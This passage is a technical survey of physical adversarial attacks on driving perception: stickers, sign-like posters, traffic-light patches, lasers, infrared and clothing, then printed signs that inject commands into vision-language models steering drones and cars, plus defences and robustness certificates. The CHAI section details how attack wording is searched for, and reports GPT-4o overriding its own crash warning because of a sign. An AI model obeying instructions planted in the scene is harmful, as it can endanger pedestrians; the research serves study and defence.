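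They attacked two classifiers that they had built. One recognized 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. The other, trained mostly on German signs, was 95.7% accurate. In stationary tests at 1.5 to 12 m, the abstract sticker design made the American classifier label the sign as the intended speed limit in all 15 photographs, and the German one in 12 of 15. They also filmed the sign from a car, starting about 76 m away and driving at up to 32 km/h. The intended misreading appeared in 84.8% of the sampled frames for the American classifier and 87.5% for the German one.

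The researchers cropped every image by hand, so these classifiers never had to find the sign. When rough random crops replaced the manual ones, the share of images with the intended label fell to 70% and 60%, although the classifiers still got the sign wrong in 90% and 100% of cases. A car also needs a detector to find the sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested earlier stickers by the same group on detectors and reported that they failed. The same critics had previously argued that physical attacks would not survive realistic changes of view, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). Eykholt and colleagues later extended their method to fool YOLO, a detector.

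### Posters that detectors read as signs

Newer attacks can work without altering a real sign. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, printed posters that detectors identified as road signs but most people did not. Such a poster, hung on a billboard or the back of a van, could make a car brake for no reason.

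DiffSign uses a text-to-image model, which turns random noise into a picture that fits a written description. It passes the picture to a detector and computes a loss, part of which measures how far the detector's confidence in "stop sign" falls short of the threshold. It then uses the gradient to adjust the starting noise and part of the text input. The search therefore covers pictures that the model can draw, such as a sign-like shape with a ghost on it, rather than every possible arrangement of pixels. Another part of the loss keeps the picture close to the description and discourages giveaways such as the word "STOP". Without the detector's part of the loss, the success rate for stop signs in digital tests fell from over 80% to 0.9%, so the description alone does not account for the result.

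Ma and colleagues filmed 60 cm posters outdoors from 0 to 30 m and at several angles. They ran the footage through YOLOv5, the detector they had used to compute the posters, and measured the share of frames in which it detected the intended sign. The overall rate was 83.3%. The poster for a 5 km/h speed limit succeeded in about 97% to 99% of frames in sun, cloud and darkness. The stop-sign poster succeeded in 85.4% of frames in sun but only 47.8% at night, and did worst at long range.

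Most people did not share the detector's mistake of accepting DiffSign images, such as a red octagon with a panda on it, as real stop signs. Of 121 participants, 21% thought that the images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for images of genuine signs. In a separate test, leaving the word off the sign cut recognition by people to 19%, while the detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of images, so it evidently relied much less on the word than people did. Only 41% of participants thought that the DiffSign images were likely to appear in daily life, so the posters are more conspicuous than the idea behind them suggests.

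The distance at which an attack starts to work matters more than its average success rate over frames. In a simulated drive, the car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs but never for SIB, a pattern from 2019. The detector recognised SIB only from about 15 m away, which was too late to affect the car's decision, according to Ma and colleagues.

### Patterns around the edge of a sign

Ji and colleagues tried to make the change to a real sign less noticeable by confining the pattern to a thin ring around the sign's edge and matching the ring's colour and texture to the surroundings. They left the number or symbol in the middle untouched. The ring covered less than 10% of the image on average. In digital tests on 265 images of Chinese signs, the attack reached peak success rates between 80% and 92% against four classifiers. It was untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success.

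The printed tests are weak evidence about driving. The altered signs were printed on A4 paper and photographed with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 m away. The classifier used to compute the pattern failed on 78.3% of these photographs. A printed sign 21 cm wide at 1.5 m looks as large as a 60 cm road sign at about 4.3 m, when a car is almost past it. At 30 m, the example camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels would show a 60 cm sign about 20 pixels wide. A ring 4% as wide as the sign would then be narrower than one pixel, and the camera would blur away most of the pattern.

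### Attacking an unfamiliar model

All these calculations need the gradient, so the attacker must have access to the network's weights. This is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights. Some black-box methods send the model many images and estimate the gradient from its outputs. Others compute the pattern on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker does have, and rely on the pattern to work on the target too. This effect, called transfer, often works to some degree, presumably because models trained on similar pictures learn to use similar features, but Ji and colleagues note that there is no widely accepted explanation of why adversarial examples work at all.

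How well a pattern transfers depends heavily on how the attacker computed it. Ma and colleagues pasted stop-sign patterns into 1,000 photographs at random sizes and angles and ran eight detectors on them. The SIB pattern came from an optimisation of individual pixels against YOLOv3, while DiffSign used YOLOv5. The success rates, in per cent of images, were:

| Detector | SIB | DiffSign |
|---|---|---|
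| YOLOv3 | 98.6 | 92.8 |
| YOLOv4 | 0.9 | 78.6 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.5 | 82.2 |
| YOLOv11 | 3.0 | 84.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.4 | 99.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | 6.7 | 100 |
| DETR | 4.3 | 42.0 |
| SSD | 1.8 | 81.8 |

The older pattern barely worked against any detector except the one it was designed to fool. DiffSign worked about as well on detectors it wasn't designed against as on YOLOv5, probably because its pictures keep the broad shape and colours of a sign, which every detector has to learn. Ma and colleagues say the reasons for this are still poorly understood.

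Transfer rates also vary with the setting. DETR detected a stop sign in 42% of the digital images, but in 99% of frames when the camera filmed a printed poster head-on in sunshine. YOLOv4 recognised the same poster in every frame filmed from within 10 m, but in only 17% of frames filmed from 25 to 30 m.

The edge patterns transferred less well to other classifiers. Photographs of the printed signs misled the source classifier 78.3% of the time and three others between 43% and 52% of the time. These rates may overstate how well the patterns would transfer to a manufacturer's model, because all four classifiers had learned from the same collection of signs and that model would have learned from different images.

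### Turning red into green

An attacker can't simply cover a traffic light with a sticker, because the light is small in the image, hard to reach, and changes its appearance every few seconds. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) placed a printed square beneath the light, where poles often carry posters. They optimised the square so that the detector would still draw a box around the light but label red as green. They judged it less realistic to make the detector miss a light or invent one, because a map can reveal a missing light and invented lights tend to appear in implausible places.

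The patches made the detectors classify red lights as green in test images from four collections, with YOLOv7 slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8. Pavlitska and colleagues give no success rates, so their results can't be compared directly with those for signs. They also tried one patch on a portable traffic light of the kind used at building sites. The digital version turned the detection from red to green, but the printed version only suppressed the red detection.

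They then tested patches on a research car driving autonomously in a closed test area. Its software blocked many attacks by combining detections from several cameras over time and checking them against a map. It filtered out false lights and set the status to "unknown" when a light was no longer detected. At junctions with several lights for the same movement, attacking one had no effect because the detection of the unaffected light took precedence. Under a clear, bright sky, the patches only slightly lowered the software's confidence.

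Under an overcast sky at a junction with a single traffic light, the patch sometimes made the software report green at medium distance, and the car continued towards the red light without slowing. Closer than 7 m, the software occasionally reported red, and the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. Within 2 m the software always reported red, but by then the car could only stop beyond the line. The distances are not entirely clear, because the description of the experiment gives a range of 1 to 7 m, while the results include successful attacks from farther away.

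If the software recovers the correct colour only 7 m from a red light, a car going faster than 25 km/h cannot stop before the light. This assumes a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², as in the earlier pedestrian example.

Earlier attacks on traffic lights used lasers. Pavlitska and colleagues describe *Rolling Colors* (2022), which aimed a laser at the car's camera. Many cameras read an image row by row, so a flashing laser can tint only the rows that contain the traffic light. The attack misled YOLOv4 and Apollo's software in simulation and in real tests, including from a moving car, and worked better for turning green into red than red into green. But the attacker had to track the car and synchronise the laser with its camera. A 2024 attack aimed the laser at the traffic light itself from up to 25 m away, and succeeded up to 100% of the time in an indoor test that imitated slow driving.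 The test covered only the classifier that identifies the colour, so the software did not have to locate the light first.

### Hiding people and relabelling roads

To hide a person, an attacker has to lower the detector's confidence that a box contains anyone. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) computed a pattern that did this to YOLOv2. A person holding a printed card of the pattern in front of their body could go undetected. They intended the attack for surveillance rather than driving, and the pattern didn't transfer well to Faster R-CNN, which has a different design.

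Attacks printed on clothing are harder because the fabric wrinkles as people move. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt!*, included this wrinkling among the transformations they used to design a shirt's pattern. The shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 74% of the time in digital tests and 57% in physical ones, while the best earlier physical method reached 18%. YOLOv2 is long out of date, so these rates are a poor guide to current pedestrian detectors.

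Distance makes a patch much harder to use on a street. At 40 m from the example camera, a card 40 cm wide is only 10 pixels across, which leaves little room for a detailed pattern. A patch also has no effect on lidar, so a system like Autoware's could still find the person carrying it. Signs and traffic lights are better targets because lidar provides no such backup for reading them.

Segmentation looks very vulnerable in digital tests. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, computed a single faint noise pattern that removed most pedestrians from a model's output when added to Cityscapes street images. The pattern left most other labels unchanged, so the output still looked like a plausible street. But an attacker would need access to the image inside the car to add noise to every pixel.

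In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving Against Real-World Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) optimised patches for street scenes and tested one outdoors as a printed billboard. It had much less effect than the digital patches, and they questioned whether such attacks matter in real driving. One likely reason for the weaker effect is that a billboard has to change the labels of pixels well outside its own area, whereas a sticker on a sign only has to change the label of the sign itself.

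### Attacks with light

An attacker can use light to change how a sign looks, for instance by projecting coloured shapes onto it and switching them off once the target has passed. Ji and colleagues point out that such attacks need expensive equipment and suitable lighting. Sunlight easily washes out projected images, and other drivers can see them.

Attackers can use infrared light, which people cannot see. Camera sensors respond to wavelengths just beyond the visible range unless a filter blocks them, and some driver-assistance cameras admit infrared to work better at night. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) shone an infrared laser at signs and tested four such cameras with two sign-recognition systems, without using the models' internal details. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases indoors with everything stationary, and in at least 80.5% outdoors with a moving vehicle. In at least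 a third of cases, it also defeated a defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports average success rates above 90% for almost all the camera positions it tested, which imitated different places within the lane. Its driving tests began only 30 m from the sign, at 10 and 30 km/h. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) criticises earlier infrared attacks for using fixed patterns and, in some cases, high-powered lasers. Its own attack uses a rapidly spinning infrared display. As the display spins, its flashes blend into a pattern in the camera's image, which the attacker can change or trigger at a chosen moment.

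Retroreflective patches send light back towards its source, so a patch that is inconspicuous by day can reflect the target car's own headlights into its camera at night. Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2024) described a first test of this attack in *WIP*. The success rate reached 100% in digital simulation but no more than 90% in physical experiments. *Trapped by Their Own Light* (Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues, 2025) developed the attack further and presented it as easier to deploy than lasers and harder to notice than stickers. An infrared filter on the camera would stop infrared attacks, with some loss of night vision, but it would not stop this one, because headlights produce visible light.

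### How practical the threat is

Attackers rarely have a manufacturer's model, and many of the best results depend on having it. Eykholt and colleagues reply that an attacker could approximate a car's model by reverse engineering, and that defences should be tested against the strongest attacker anyway. The second point is a good reason for white-box research, but it doesn't show that white-box success rates apply on the street. Attacks that also work on models they weren't computed on are better evidence. DiffSign greatly weakens the objection about access for invented signs, and the success Ma and colleagues report against two production cars weakens it further. For traffic lights, the strongest physical result still comes from a patch computed with full access to the car's detector.

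Attacks are also limited by range, which a per-frame success rate may not show. An attack that fools the model in 85% of frames may work throughout the approach, or it may fail in the distant frames that determine whether the car brakes. The result also depends on how the software combines frames. If it takes a majority vote over five frames and the errors are independent, an attack that works in 84.8% of frames succeeds in 97% of votes, while one that works in 40% of frames succeeds in only 32%. Voting thus makes weak attacks less reliable and strong ones more reliable. Real errors in successive frames are not independent, but an attack still has to succeed in most frames to benefit from voting, and the traffic-light patches often did not.

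The most awkward objection is that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign needs no mathematics and can simply knock the sign over, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). That works on every model and from every angle. Wind sometimes knocks signs over too, so a safe car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

Researchers who study attacks answer that human drivers notice a fallen sign and can report it. *Invisible Reflections* makes this argument for infrared light, which people can't see or defend against. Ma and colleagues argue that a poster resembling an advertisement attracts less suspicion than a damaged sign and doesn't require tampering with a sign. These differences matter mainly to an attacker who wants to affect automated cars and spare human drivers, or to remain undetected for a long time,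 because someone who just wants to cause a crash has easier options.

A map that stores permanent signs would help against both kinds of sabotage, because it would still show a stop sign that someone had knocked over or covered with stickers. Posters that imitate signs are harder to deal with, because software that ignored every sign not on the map would also ignore temporary speed limits at roadworks.

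## Written signs that redirect vision-language models

To mislead a detector, an attacker needs a pattern that it misreads, but if a system can read text, the attacker can write a message instead. Some experimental driving and drone systems can read text because they use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. According to *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), these models are appealing because developers can't collect training images of every odd situation a vehicle will meet, and a model trained on a vast range of text and pictures may respond sensibly to situations that no driving dataset contains.

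Inside such a model, one component converts the image $I$ into vectors and another does the same for the developer's written prompt $p$. A language model then processes both together to produce its answer:

$$y=f_l\big(f_v(I),\,f_t(p)\big).$$

A vision-language model processes the words on a photographed sign and the words typed by its developer in the same network, and nothing in this design marks the developer's words as instructions and the sign's text as part of the scene. Security researchers call it prompt injection when a model follows instructions in material it was only supposed to examine. The problem is already known from chatbots that read web pages or emails.

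In prompt injection, the model reads the sign correctly but treats its text as an instruction when it shouldn't, whereas stickers on a stop sign work by making the classifier output the wrong label. Reading signs more accurately doesn't fix this and may make it worse. Burbano and colleagues found that their signs carried over to new images better against GPT-4o than against a smaller model, and attribute this to GPT-4o's better text recognition.

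### Searching for words and colours

The attacker in CHAI can place a sign where the camera will see it and can send test images to the model, but cannot access its weights. The attacker also knows the developer's prompt, which is a strong assumption, though prompts do leak. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) drops a related assumption, that the attacker knows the user's query, and still reports success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation.

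A sign with a plain command often fails. In one of Burbano and colleagues' examples, the model kept the car stopped for pedestrians despite the sign, but told it to go when the same word appeared in different colours. They therefore search over both wording and appearance for the sign $\pi$ that works on the most images:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i;\pi))=y_i^{t}\big].$$

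Here $g$ pastes the sign into image $I_i$, $y_i^t$ is the answer the attacker wants, and each image scores 1 if the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise.

The search starts with the wording. A second language model, GPT-4, is given a description of the task and the target's prompt, and proposes short phrases. Software pastes each phrase into the images, records how often it works, and returns the results to GPT-4, which proposes another until there is a short list of candidates. An optimiser then samples combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, keeps the best ones, and samples more like them. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the wording matters most, but a sign's appearance can determine whether it works, and the researchers don't yet know why.

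### What counts as success

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller one with public weights. Each model performed three tasks:

- In the landing task, a drone had to choose the safer of two rooftops, one of them crowded, and the attacker wanted it on the crowded one.
- In the tracking task, a drone running a system called CloudTrack had to find a particular police car, and the attacker wanted it to pick a civilian car.
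- In the driving task, a system called DriveLM put a series of questions to the model about six camera views and then asked for an action, such as braking. The attacker wanted a dangerous action instead.

The driving images came from nuScenes, a collection of real street photographs, and the drone images from a simulator. There were just over a hundred images in all. For each task, one set served to design the sign and another to test it on scenes that the optimiser had not used. The baseline was SceneTAP, an earlier method in which a vision-language model chooses text and a position for one particular image. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. The rates, in per cent, were:

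| Task | Model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | New images, no sign | New images, CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0 | 6.3 | 72.8 | 0 | 71.4 |
| Landing | InternVL | 15.5 | 26.5 | 66.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0 | 77.0 | 92.0 | 0 | 91.0 |
| Tracking | InternVL | 14.5 | 42.5 | 92.5 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.2 | 55.7 | 81.8 | 2.1 | 81.9 |
| Driving | InternVL | 29.4 | 47.7 | 54.7 | 33.1 | 51.3 |

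The university's account gives attack success rates of 95.5% for tracking, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for landing. Only the driving figure matches the paper's results, which are about 92% for tracking and 73% for landing. The other two figures still appear in the paper's introduction, but the conference slides by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) put the maximum at 92%. The university also describes the 81.8% as success "on driverless cars", but it is how often GPT-4o chose the attacker's action when answering about edited photographs.

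The results for GPT-4o are strong because the model almost never gave the attacker's answer without a sign, and the rates barely changed on new images. InternVL's driving result is much weaker. On new images, the model gave the attacker's answer 33% of the time with no sign present. Adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points, and the reported margins of error overlap. If the sign never changed an answer that already suited the attacker, it changed about 27% of the other answers.

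Designing one sign for many images makes it reusable. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each landing image, GPT-4o gave the attacker's intended answer 84% of the time on those images but only 48% on new ones. The comparison with SceneTAP is also somewhat uneven, because SceneTAP makes a single attempt per image while CHAI learns from its failures.

An adversarial patch computed from pixels did worse in the landing task, succeeding 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image and 40% when it covered 64%. But Burbano and colleagues tested it on a different model, LLaVA-1.6, which may explain part of the gap.

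"Command hijacking" describes the driving task better than the drone tasks. The driving signs give the vehicle instructions, while the drone signs make false claims about a roof or a car. A model that accepts a false label on a car misidentifies the car, which is still a misreading, but one caused by relying on the text rather than by faulty vision.

### From answers to movement

Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, with one clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs. This result comes only from simulation, on one repeated flight path.

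In a physical test, researchers printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot car in a university building, either on another robot or beside the route. The model received camera frames and answered with commands such as "stop". GPT-4o gave the attacker's command 4% of the time without a sign, 88% with the sign on the other robot and 93% with it beside the route. For InternVL, the rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. These figures don't show how often the car crashed. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a crash, then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe.

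Signs are easy to read in a corridor, but with the example camera used for pedestrians, letters 15 cm tall are only about 7 pixels high at 21 m, the stopping distance from 50 km/h on a dry road. Affecting a car at that speed would take much larger letters or a sharper camera.

### Answers without a picture

CHAI relies on a model giving a few words more weight than the people and obstacles around them. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much vision-language models use the rest of the image. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs based on DriveLM's data. The team ran twelve models on clean images, on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as darkness, fog and a failed camera, and on black images, which left the models with only the question.

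Corrupting the images had little effect on most models' scores. GPT-4o's score for questions about the scene, as graded by another language model, went from 35.4 to 35.3, while people's scores fell from 47.7 to 38.3. GPT-4o scored 36.5 when the images were black, so its steady score is not evidence of robustness. With black images, it also kept about 96% of its score on open questions about what other road users would do and how the car should respond.

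Grading by a language model can reward a fluent explanation of a wrong answer, so the multiple-choice results are more informative. For questions about how an object was moving, with three options each, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
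| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

People scored 93.3% with clean images. Four of the models did about as well with a black image as with a clean one, apparently because the question names the camera and the object's position in its image, which let a model guess how the object is probably moving. The other three dropped by more than 20 points, so they did depend on the picture. Two of those fell well below the 33% expected from guessing, possibly because they often declined to answer, which would be the right response.

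Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in questions about the car's own steering and speed, but that result means little. GPT-4o scored 25.5% with the image and 24.0% without it, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Because the model did only about as well as guessing when it had the image, removing the image could hardly lower its score.

Some models could recognise that an image was corrupted but didn't mention it unless prompted. When the question named the corruption, several models gave fewer correct answers, often because they now said they couldn't answer from the image. LLaVA-1.5 identified the type of bad weather in more than 60% of cases when asked, yet kept answering "going ahead" regardless of the scene.

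*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found related problems when it tested six open models on yes-or-no questions about 520 images. In the bad-weather part, all six did better on night scenes than on clear daytime ones, whereas ordinary detectors do worse at night. This is probably because "yes" is usually the right answer at night to questions such as whether to turn on the headlights, so a model that favours caution scores well without examining the scene closely. On negated questions in the same part, five of the six scored near or below chance, while Qwen2.5-VL got 73% right.

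Gangisetty and colleagues also added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear scenes, and the models changed 13% to 39% of their answers. The researchers treat the low figures as a sign that models ignore the weather. But some answers should stay the same in fog, and a changed answer can be worse than the original, so this measure can't show which model responds best.

In both studies, the models relied heavily on words, whether in the question or in the scene. DriveBench doesn't show that these models are blind to images, since GPT-4o had to see the signs in CHAI to follow them. *Vision and Language* (2026) points out that question benchmarks like DriveBench usually don't test whether a vehicle brakes or yields more safely.

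### Defences

Burbano and colleagues propose filtering text out of images, training models to disregard written commands, and adapting mathematical guarantees developed against patches, but they did not test any of these. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues tested defences in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), but on a robot arm rather than a vehicle. They showed three models photographs of a table with food, baskets and a printed note, and asked for a plan to sort the food. Across 20 notes, the attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

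In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. This fits the idea that the models read the note correctly and then deferred to it, though an explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. Samarakoon and colleagues say Qwen resisted the attacks because it pays less attention to text. That seems incomplete, because by their own counts Qwen mentioned the note and rejected it in about 345 trials and complied in only 90.

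They tried three defences against the same notes, which reduced the success rates (in per cent) as follows:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| Prompt says to ignore text in the scene | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second query checks the plan | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Software covers all text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table shows how the defences handle an attacker who doesn't know about them. Samarakoon and colleagues did not test notes optimised to beat the defences, leaving that to future work. An attacker who knew that software was covering text could look for lettering that the text finder misses but the model can still read. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of attacks on wearable cameras, describes research on physical-world injection as limited.

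Covering text was harmless on the sorting table because the task didn't require reading, but a car has to read signs, including temporary ones that aren't on its map. Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication works only where the trusted parties are known in advance, which isn't the case on a public street. A mathematical guarantee that no region the size of a sign can change the car's decision would also prevent the car from responding to a genuine stop sign.

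Telling a model to ignore instructions may also do little against false claims. Notes that only labelled a basket never worked on the robot arm, but the operator had already said where to put the food. In CHAI's landing task, the model had to choose where to land, and a false claim about the roof was often enough to determine its choice.

Burbano and colleagues conclude that a vehicle must judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and its mission. A separate system, based on lidar for instance, could do part of this by blocking any action that would hit someone. A sign could still send a car down the wrong street, but sending it into a pedestrian would be much harder. None of the CHAI experiments included such a check.

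### How close the tested systems are to products

The agents in CHAI were general-purpose models with a driving or flying prompt, and one of them, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Burbano and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that commercial controllers allow developers to install such models. Their example is PX4, an open-source autopilot used mainly in drones. It shows that someone could build a product this way, but it isn't evidence that manufacturers do. The argument is weaker for cars because GPT-4o runs in the cloud, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m for every second of delay.

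*VGGDrive* (2026), a research system designed for driving, adapts the open vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to tasks that include planning the car's path. This kind of training might teach a model to rely more on the road and less on stray text, but Burbano and colleagues doubt that it would stop an attacker unless the training included attacks. DriveBench gives mixed evidence on whether such training makes a model use the images. When the images were blacked out, the version of DriveLM trained on driving data saw its score for predicting other road users' movements fall from 44.3 to 4.7, but its planning score fell only from 68.7 to 65.2.

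## Mathematical guarantees against misreading

A successful attack shows that someone can mislead a model, but a failed one shows very little, because a better attack might work. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the label that a model gives to one particular image. Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, use the standard definition. A network $F$ is robust at an image $x$ if

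$$F(x')=F(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

With $\epsilon$ = 10 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 24 may change to anything from 14 to 34, and every other value may also change by up to 10 at the same time.

The proof shows that a classifier's label will stay the same under small changes to the image, but that label can still be wrong. For example, a classifier can read a red light as green and keep doing so when the image changes slightly. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which a proof exists.

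### Verifying a network

A verification tool takes a trained network and an image and looks for a counterexample, an image within the limit that gets a different label. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

To prove that no misreading exists, the tool computes bounds on the network's outputs. Suppose the "stop" score is $x+0.1$ and the "speed limit" score is $x$, where $x$ is a pixel value between 0 and 1. The "stop" score is always higher by 0.1. But bounding the two scores separately gives 0.1 to 1.1 for "stop" and 0 to 1 for "speed limit", which shows only that the difference lies between −0.9 and 1.1. If the tool splits the range of $x$ into eleven equal parts and repeats the calculation for each, the lower bound on the difference is slightly above zero in every part, which completes the proof.

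Splitting every input doesn't work for images. A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 values, and halving the range of each gives $2^{2700}$ cases. The best tools get tighter bounds by tracking how the scores depend on the same inputs, and they split only where the bounds are still too loose.

These tools compete every year at VNN-COMP, and Postovan and Erașcu contributed a set of traffic-sign problems. The set uses three small classifiers of German signs, with accuracies between 81.5% and 96.5%, in which nearly all the weights are +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. Each classifier is tested on three images at five limits (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 out of 255), which makes 45 cases, and the tools get eight minutes for each. No tool proved any of the cases in 2023, in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*)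 or in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

That mostly reflects failures of the classifiers rather than the tools. In 2025, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples in 43 of the 45 cases, so at most two could have had a proof. Only 36 cases allow changes larger than 1 out of 255, so at least seven of the nine with the smallest limit had counterexamples too. In 2026, the same tool found counterexamples in 36 cases and left nine unresolved.

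Networks trained to be easier to verify do much better. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs of ten kinds of object, Ladner and colleagues list a network with 83.5% ordinary accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy for changes of up to 2/255. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in their list is 35.5%, and ordinary accuracy falls to 57.2%. The proofs also take a lot of computing time. For the first network, α,β-CROWN reached its limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer on 658 of 10,000 images, a total of more than seven days. A car's camera delivers perhaps 30 images a second, so developers can verify a sample of test images in advance but not the images the camera records on the road.

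Detectors are harder to verify, and the competition uses a heavily simplified YOLO network that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Such an image is only slightly taller than the 43-pixel pedestrian in the earlier example. The tool has to prove that at least one box still identifies the same object, which doesn't rule out extra boxes around objects that don't exist. The best tool in 2026 proved 66 of 72 cases.

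Another set covers camera movement instead of independent changes to pixels. Tools proved 93 of 100 cases, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Autoware's default allowance for vibration is one degree, which is 4,000 times that angle.

The tools that produce these proofs can be wrong. In a 2025 set of 50 test cases, each with a hidden counterexample, one tool wrongly reported proofs for 12 cases and another for 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that worked on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the computers in cars round numbers.

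### Smoothing with random noise

Randomised smoothing doesn't examine the inside of the network, so it can handle much larger networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$. To label an image, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy, and outputs the most common label. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

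Suppose that there are only two labels, red and green, and that $f$ labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies red. An attacker now changes the image by an amount of size $r$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its values. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible $f$ has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with red on the near side and green on the far side. A share $p$ of the noise falls on the red side, so the boundary lies at a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original image, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. The change moves the image $r$ closer to the boundary, and the share of red copies falls to

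$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

Red keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which means as long as $r$ is below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma$ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, the radius $R$ is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. After a change of size 0.2, at least 68% of the copies would still be classified as red.

A sticker changes an image far more than the certificate allows. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If a sticker changes 10% of them by 0.5 each, the total change has size $\sqrt{307\times0.25}$, or about 8.8, which is 27 times the certified radius. Covering that change at the same $p$ would require noise with a standard deviation of nearly 7, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. The certificate does cover a change of about 1.5 out of 255 to every value at once, which is enough for faint digital noise but not for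 anything an attacker could stick on a sign.

Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The last column of the table below expresses each radius as an equal change to every value of a 224 by 224 pixel image.

| Radius | Certified accuracy (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Equal change per value (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 | 0.3 |
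| 1.0 | 37 | 57 | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 57 | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 44 | 2.0 |

These results date from 2019, so they are a poor guide to what newer networks could achieve, but the formula for the radius hasn't changed.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the software has to estimate it from samples, which makes smoothing slow. A radius of 0.5 with $\sigma$ = 0.25 requires $p$ to be at least 97.7%. To establish that with 99.9% confidence, the software needs about 300 noisy copies of each image, even if every copy gets the same label. At 30 images a second, the network would have to run about 9,000 times a second for one camera.

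### Covering up the patch

Certificates against patches hold for any change confined to one small area of the image. *PatchCleanser* (2021) protects classifiers by covering parts of the image with a set of masks, chosen so that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it is.

The software classifies the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it outputs that label, which must be the one it gives when the patch is hidden. If some disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every other mask to it in turn. It accepts the minority answer only if every second-round answer matches it. A wrong answer fails this check because one of the added masks hides the patch.

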